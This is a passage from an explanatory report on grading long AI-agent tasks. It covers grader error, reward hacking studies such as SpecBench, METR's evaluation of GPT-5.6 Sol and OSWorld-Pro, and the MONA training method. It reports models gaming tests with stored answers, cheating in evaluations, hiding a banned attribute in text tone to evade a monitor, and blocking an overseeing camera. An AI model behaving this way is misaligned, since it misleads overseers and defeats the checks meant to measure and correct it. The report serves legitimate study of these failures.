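Suppose a developer compares many versions of an agent. Let *V* be a version's true value relative to the average version, and ε the grader's error, so that the grade is *G* = *V* + ε. If *V* and ε are independent and both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true value of a version with grade *G* is

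$$E[V \mid G] = G\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

If the error variance is a quarter of the variance in true value, 80% of an apparent gain is real. If the two variances are equal, 50% is real, so a version that scores ten points above the mean is on average five points better than the mean.

If true value and grading error each have a standard deviation of four points, the highest of 100 grades will be about 14 points above average, but the version that earned it will be only about 7 points better than average. A perfect grader would have found one about 10 points better.

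Averaging four independent grades per version would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the real share of the differences between versions' grades from 50% to 80%. On long tasks, this takes a lot of time and compute if each grade requires a new attempt.

The formula doesn't cover rare but very large errors. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting full marks without doing the work, and no honest attempt gets full marks. A developer who grades a single attempt has a 1% chance of ending up with a false solution, while one who keeps the best of 100 attempts has a 63% chance.

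In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined those features. For one task, writing a C compiler, a search program called AIDE generated several candidates and kept the one with the highest score on the visible tests. One candidate was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE instead chose a candidate that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

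### Errors that training can learn

Reward hacking means raising the grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading or the task setup instead of doing the work. In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to exploit such a flaw more and more often, but only if the flaw is repeatable.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a grading error random if its likelihood depends only on whether the answer is right, and not otherwise on the task or the response. An error is systematic if it depends on something else about the response, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors, for example by producing the keyword, but not random ones.

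In training methods that compare several attempts at the same task, random errors weaken the signal by a factor of

$$J = 1 - (\text{false-accept rate}) - (\text{false-reject rate})$$

A grader that passes 60% of failed episodes and fails 5% of successful ones has a *J* of 0.35. If its errors were random, training would still push in the right direction, but with about a third of the strength it would have with an error-free grader.

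*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how different grading errors affect training. The researchers trained two small models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program could check every answer correctly, so they could add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy. With a correct grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
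|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to correct | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
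| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The two keywords had different effects because the models learned to add "Certainly" and mostly keep their correct working, but with "python" they learned to write a short program and make up its output.

Egashira and colleagues found that a grader that accepted near-misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models. A developer who compares graders by their accuracy on a fixed set of trajectories could therefore choose the one that produces the worse model.

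*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that what a developer can observe during ordinary training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It proposes auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training.

Egashira and colleagues tried a similar remedy, using the correct grader for some training steps. One step in ten was enough to prevent most of the early plateaus, but they needed the correct grader at every second step to prevent the collapse.

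Correctly grading one training step in ten takes little effort when the tasks are arithmetic problems. Each step used 256 attempts, so a run of 500 steps would need 12,800 correctly graded attempts. If each attempt took 3.15 hours of human work, the time AgentHorizon's annotators needed to review a recording, the grading would take about 40,000 hours.

### Contact with the scoring environment

An agent that works for hours in a terminal has more opportunities to find test files, scoring code or stored answers, and more time for exploits that take many steps. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that several sources have observed exploits becoming longer and more complex.

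There is good evidence that agents exploit scoring more often when they have access to the scoring environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. In the ordinary setup, which resembles that of many public benchmarks, 6.5% of runs involved an exploit. Stricter output checks, protected scoring files and other safeguards reduced this to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). Restricting file access alone reduced exploits by about 37%.

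The evidence that longer work leads to more exploits is less clear. Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off or declined slightly. The fifth task in each chain was the first whose result the agent couldn't check itself. Thaman thinks this probably caused the jump. If so, the type of task mattered more than the number.

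Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat. If it exploited 1% of tasks regardless of chain length, about 5% of five-task chains would contain an exploit. Thaman also ran only five chains of each length per model, or 65 at each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five chains with an exploit.

Thaman's harder task versions are a better test, because they required more honest work but left the exploits unchanged. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the increase for Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance. The harder versions also had tighter time limits, misleading files and stricter requirements, so the extra length may not have caused the increases.

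### Work that the grader doesn't check

Long tasks can also produce more work than the grader examines. In SpecBench, the gap between the visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

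The number of visible tests hardly changed with task size. The short tasks averaged 53 tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the long ones averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines. Each test in the long tasks therefore had to cover almost nine times as much code, which may account for much of the trend.

Deliberate cheating accounted for only a minority of the gap. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together, such as a database that could join tables and group rows but not do both in one query. The visible tests scored this work and the false compiler too highly, so training on those scores would reinforce both.

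Adding visible tests for combinations of features narrowed the gap on some tasks and widened it on others. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

SpecBench shows that a fixed number of tests can become a worse measure of the work as the work grows. Zhao and colleagues graded only the finished programs, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge skips most of a long record. An agent might learn to make mistakes in the parts the judge skips, or to add pointless steps if the judge scores padded trajectories higher, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Thaman trained agents to test this.

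### Few honest successes to reward

When an agent rarely succeeds, false accepts and cheating account for a larger share of its passes. Suppose an agent earns a pass by cheating in 2% of attempts, whatever the length of the task. Cheating then accounts for about 2% of its passes on short tasks where it succeeds honestly 80% of the time, and about 17% on long tasks where it succeeds honestly 10% of the time.

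Some training methods would make this worse. GRPO, a common one, has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of four attempts pass, each passing attempt scores 0.58. If only one passes, it scores 1.73, so training reinforces it three times as strongly. When the only pass comes from cheating, the cheating gets all of that reinforcement.

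*h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which an agent earns a reward only if it gets every step right. In this model, rewards are so scarce on long tasks that the number of attempts needed for a useful training signal grows exponentially with the number of steps. Training on short tasks first avoids this problem, because each stage raises the success rate on the next.

The idea that models cheat more when correct answers are scarce is an inference. Egashira and colleagues found that a rare habit that made answers worse usually disappeared, because correct answers earned rewards more reliably. The habit might persist if correct answers were very rare, but the study didn't test this because its models already solved about 20% of the problems when training began.

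### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. The model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
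| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules accurately measures the model's ability to do the work. Counting cheating as failure underestimates that ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

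METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believes the model is not significantly ahead of others in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The missing data suggest that the cheating was repeatable. METR usually runs each task six times, so a task loses all its data only if the model cheats in every run. If GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at random in half of its runs, then on average fewer than one of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more would have lost all its data. Several did, which implies that the model either cheated in well over half of its runs on long tasks or cheated on particular tasks nearly every time.

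METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in every run of one machine-learning research task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, the set that contained the research task. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software that ran the agent was different.

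METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't break down the cheating rate by task length. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. URIBurner's summary of it, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Without the same figure for shorter tasks, this doesn't show that length increases cheating. Even if the share were lower on short tasks, the difference could be due to fewer honest successes on long tasks rather than more cheating.

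OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, "particularly over long trajectories", as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In OpenAI's simulations based on its employees' coding tasks, the model did something a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to in about one task in 400. That rate is not broken down by task length, and it includes behavior other than cheating on a grade.

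### The shortage of long reference tasks

METR has few long tasks to replace the lost data. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had measured how long people took on only five of the 31, compared with six of the earlier 14, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

Only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, so each accounts for 20 percentage points of the average success rate at that length. If two are dropped because of cheating, the average depends on only three tasks. More runs of the same tasks would reduce the effect of luck on each task's score, but wouldn't show how the model does on other long tasks.

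New tasks can also have flaws. In the same update, METR revised 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to exploit. Such flaws may be harder to find in a task that takes days, because fewer people will have worked through it.

### Training experiments that vary length

METR's results come from testing, not training. GPT-5.6 Sol received no reward for its score, so the evaluation could not reinforce its behaviour. In its 2025 post, METR interprets cheating in tests as evidence that a model learned to cheat during training on similar tasks. That is plausible, but cheating in tests doesn't show whether the training tasks were long or short.

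Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models offers some support for a link between reinforcement learning and exploits. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, because their later training also differed in other ways. The comparison also didn't vary episode length.

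Models can learn reward hacking from short tasks. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, they learned it from arithmetic problems that take a few lines to solve. In one version, the grader rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the program misclassify its answers.

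No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied episode length during training and measured the effect on reward hacking. *h1* varies the length of training tasks, but it analyzes how quickly a model learns to succeed. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn training to future work, but suggests that reward hacking may become more pronounced there because a model could exploit the reward through a series of actions instead of a single shortcut.

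Researchers could test this with Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, because a program can check the total with little computation at any length. They could give the grader the same flaw at every length, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain keyword, and compare how quickly the models learn to exploit it.

Separating the effect of length from the effect of scarce honest successes would require two series of experiments. In the first, each addition would get easier as the chain got longer, so that every model started with the same success rate. In the second, the additions would stay equally hard, and success would fall with length. If models exploited the flaw more on long tasks only in the second series, the cause would be the lack of honest successes to reward.

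## Grading steps and milestones instead of the end result

An agent that rarely finishes a long task may still complete much of it. Process grading lets a developer give credit for that partial work by grading steps or milestones as well as the end result. Someone splits the task into parts, a grader judges each part, and a rule combines the grades, for instance by averaging them or requiring every part to pass.

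Suppose an agent must complete the nine parts of a task in order and has an 80% chance of completing each part it attempts. It finishes the task in 13% of attempts (0.8⁹). A grader that checks only the end result gives the other 87% the same zero. Counting completed parts would distinguish the 20% of attempts that failed at the first part from the 3% that failed at the last.

### The migration in four milestones

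In the database migration, the company could grade the agent at four milestones: writing the conversion script, copying the tables, repairing errors and connecting the software. Comparing the copied text with the original at the second milestone would catch the shortened notes before the agent built anything on the damaged copy. The company would then only have to look for the cause in the steps taken so far.

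After the task is split, the grader still needs to know what to check. If the second milestone is only "all tables copied", a grader who just counts rows would still pass it. Splitting also doesn't make the record quicker to read. A grader who reads 20 random steps in each 750-step part has a 2.7% chance of reading any particular step, the same as a grader who reads 80 random steps from all 3,000.

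Steps that pass separately can also fail together. Suppose the agent copies the tables to a new database and connects the software to it a day later, but customers' orders keep going into the old database in between. The copying step passes because the tables matched when the grader compared them, and the connection step passes because the software starts and displays the data. But the new database is missing a day's orders, and only comparing the two databases after the switch would show this.

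Grading by milestones also misses harm that happens after the last milestone. The new server might be fast enough for everyday work but too slow for the accountants' year-end reports, which the company would discover in December.

### OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can grade the parts of computer tasks. It used 305 tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent has to complete in order. A language model wrote the subgoals and people corrected them. In one example, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title, and save the presentation under a new name.

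Annotators then went through recorded agent runs, which averaged 55 steps. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible in the environment, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. In the example, clicking "New Slide" makes progress on the second subgoal and completes it if the slide appears in the right place.

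The work produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours, or about 18 minutes per step including review. Reviewers labelled every run themselves before seeing the annotator's labels, and agreement was high, with a κ between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the label. In LongRCA Bench, annotators looking for the step that caused a failure chose the same one only 40% of the time. It seems much easier to judge what a step achieved than to identify which step made a run fail.

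The table compares the reviewers with two judges at their highest reasoning setting. The first four rows show macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels so that a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| | Human reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
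| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Subgoals with the correct final status | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Average error in the task score | 4.0 points | 7.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Cost of judging all 305 tasks | | $249.60 | $15.45 |

The judges were good at recognising completed subgoals but poor at judging feasibility and progress. The completion score makes them look somewhat better than they were, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted each label only if the judge had got the previous one right. The final status score is easier to interpret. Sol was right 94.1% of the time, while a judge that always answered "completed" would have been right 65.3% of the time, the share of subgoals that were completed.

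Mistakes about feasibility can make a grade unfair. If a menu option doesn't exist, a judge may still assume that the agent failed to find it. People labeled the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps, while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues later compared agents, they used the human labels to decide which subgoals counted.

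Judging with Sol cost about 82 cents per task. Human labelling took more than 16 hours per task, which would cost about $330 at a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour. The judge still had to read the whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, and only the GPT-5.6 models could accept requests that large. The paper doesn't report accuracy by run length, so it's unclear whether judges label steps less accurately in longer runs, as they did in AgentProcessBench.

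Combining the subgoals into one strict verdict also makes grading errors compound again. Sol graded new runs by 14 models, and an agent passed a task only if it completed every feasible subgoal. If Sol graded each subgoal with 94.1% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get every subgoal right in only 57% of tasks, given an average of 9.2 subgoals per task. The true share is probably higher, because an agent that gets stuck usually fails all the later subgoals too, and those failures are easy to recognise.

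Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tasks, at 77.7%. The top five models scored within three points of each other, and with one run per task, the standard error of each score is about 2.4 points. The step labels may be more useful than the ranking. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions, which a check of the final files would not have revealed.

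### MONA

When developers grade individual steps in reinforcement learning, the training method usually also gives each step credit for later rewards. An agent can therefore benefit from an early step that makes a later grade easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to remove that benefit, called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *i* that leads to the highest expected value of

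$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where each *r* is the reward for one step and γ sets how much later rewards count. With MONA, training considers only

$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

Each action's grade combines its immediate reward with the approval of an overseer, such as a person or another model, that forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers promising.

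Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and the second grade is the share of those tests that the program passes. The two methods would teach different behaviour with these grades.

| | Grade for the tests | Grade for the program | Ordinary training rewards the tests with | MONA rewards the tests with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
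| Easy tests | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

Ordinary training (here with γ = 1) favours the easy tests because they make the second step easier. MONA favours the thorough tests, although the overseer only slightly prefers them and may never have considered that an agent could write easy tests to help itself later. But if the overseer had given the easy tests a score of 0.95, MONA would also have taught the agent to write them.

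Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a diagram of what each action can affect. An agent has an incentive to influence something only if that leads to a reward that counts in its training. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. So it has no incentive to prepare to exploit the final grade, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

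MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming example, the agent could still write a program that returns stored answers, like the false compiler in SpecBench. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

### Three test environments

The first environment was a real version of the programming example, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. A language model checked whether the agent's tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to write simple tests, such as a set in which every correct answer was the same. Their tests passed the language model's check and their programs passed those tests, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Agents trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

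Both groups had the same step grades, so grading the tests separately was not enough to prevent the exploit. Ordinary training still rewarded the agent for writing tests that made the second step easier.

In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the text. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the difference to decide. Changing only the nationality made this agent's decisions much worse, but had no effect on the agent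 trained with MONA.

The third was a simple grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode after one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn another reward. Agents that considered only the next reward didn't learn to block the camera, while those that considered rewards many steps ahead did. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to consider more future rewards to do the task at all, which brought it closer to learning to block the camera.

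These experiments are small for a method meant for very capable systems. The two language-model environments had only two steps per episode, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

### The overseer's foresight

If the approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. The proof requires the overseer to know that expected reward, and knowing it is the hard part of grading a long task. In the migration, an overseer who approved the conversion script without noticing the 255-character limit would have rewarded the mistake.

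Observing what happens next to improve the forecasts can bring back the exploit. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its result as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its text.

The MONA paper therefore advises against basing approval on the outcomes of the agent's actions. This conflicts with hindsight grading, which relies on those outcomes. In the migration example, the customer's complaint six weeks later would not reduce the reward for the script that caused it under MONA. MONA is more useful when the agent could manipulate the outcome itself, and hindsight grading is more useful when the main danger is that the grader will believe a false claim, such as the chatbot's claim that a television had 8K resolution.

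The only extension of MONA so far appears to be a small one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalysed the original team's released results for a neural network in the grid environment. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never did this, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. The reanalysis confirms the published difference but did not independently repeat the training.

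Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. This one had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough either to exploit the camera or to behave as intended.

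### Unfamiliar methods and new targets

Both MONA and ordinary step grades can discourage good methods that the grader doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer who graded each move would probably have discouraged it. Partly because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

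A fixed list of milestones can have a similar effect. One OSWorld-Pro task asks for a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation. The labelling rules count a step only towards the subgoal the agent was just working on or the next one on the list. An agent that started the report before adding totals to the spreadsheet would not fit the list, even if it finished everything correctly.

Step grades and final success can also move in opposite directions during training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents only on a reward for the whole trajectory. In one environment, DeepCoder-MT, that reward rose by 0.331 while the average step reward fell by 0.097. Training on the end result may have made individual steps worse, or the step grades may have undervalued steps that helped later on.

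To settle this, researchers would have to measure how much each step contributed, for example by rerunning the agent from the points just before and just after it. Detecting a five-percentage-point change in a success rate near 50% would take about 1,600 reruns from each point. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) concludes that measuring the effect of individual steps is too expensive to be practical, even where it is possible in theory.

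Agents can also learn to exploit step grades. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model scored every reply in a simulated conversation, and the average score was the agent's reward. The scores kept rising during training, but results on MindEval, a separate evaluation, improved at first and then declined. The agent had learned habits that raised its scores, such as asking several questions at once.

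How a developer combines the grades affects what the agent learns to exploit. OSWorld-Pro's labels usually don't count checking finished work as progress. If a developer rewarded the share of steps that made progress, the agent would have a reason to check its work less. If the developer added up the progress steps instead, the agent could get more reward by splitting the same work into smaller steps. Rewarding each subgoal once, when the agent first completes it, avoids both problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that process grades could serve as training rewards, but they haven't tested this.

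### Choosing what to grade

Step grades work best when every good method has to reach the same intermediate results and a grader can check them reliably. In the migration, for example, the copied tables must match the originals however the agent copies them. Step grades also make sense before an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment or an email to customers, because a grade at the end would come too late.

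Critics of step grades have the stronger case when many methods could work and a program can verify the result. A proof checker can accept a strange but valid proof that a reviewer would have rejected halfway through. The same applies to software written to an exact specification, provided that the agent can't tamper with the checks.

In open-ended research, grading the steps and grading the end result are both unreliable. A failed experiment may be a useful step, and reviewers may disagree about the finished paper. Graders can still use step grades to enforce rules, such as keeping the raw data and reporting every experiment, without deciding which idea the agent should pursue. MONA would also limit the agent to ideas that the overseer expects to work. That restriction is easier to justify if the agent could influence the final evaluation, for example by choosing the tests for its own hypothesis.

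For the migration, the company could let the agent choose how to convert the data. The company could then compare every field after the copy and compare the databases again after the switch. It could also require an engineer's approval before anyone wipes the old server, because wiping it made the loss permanent.
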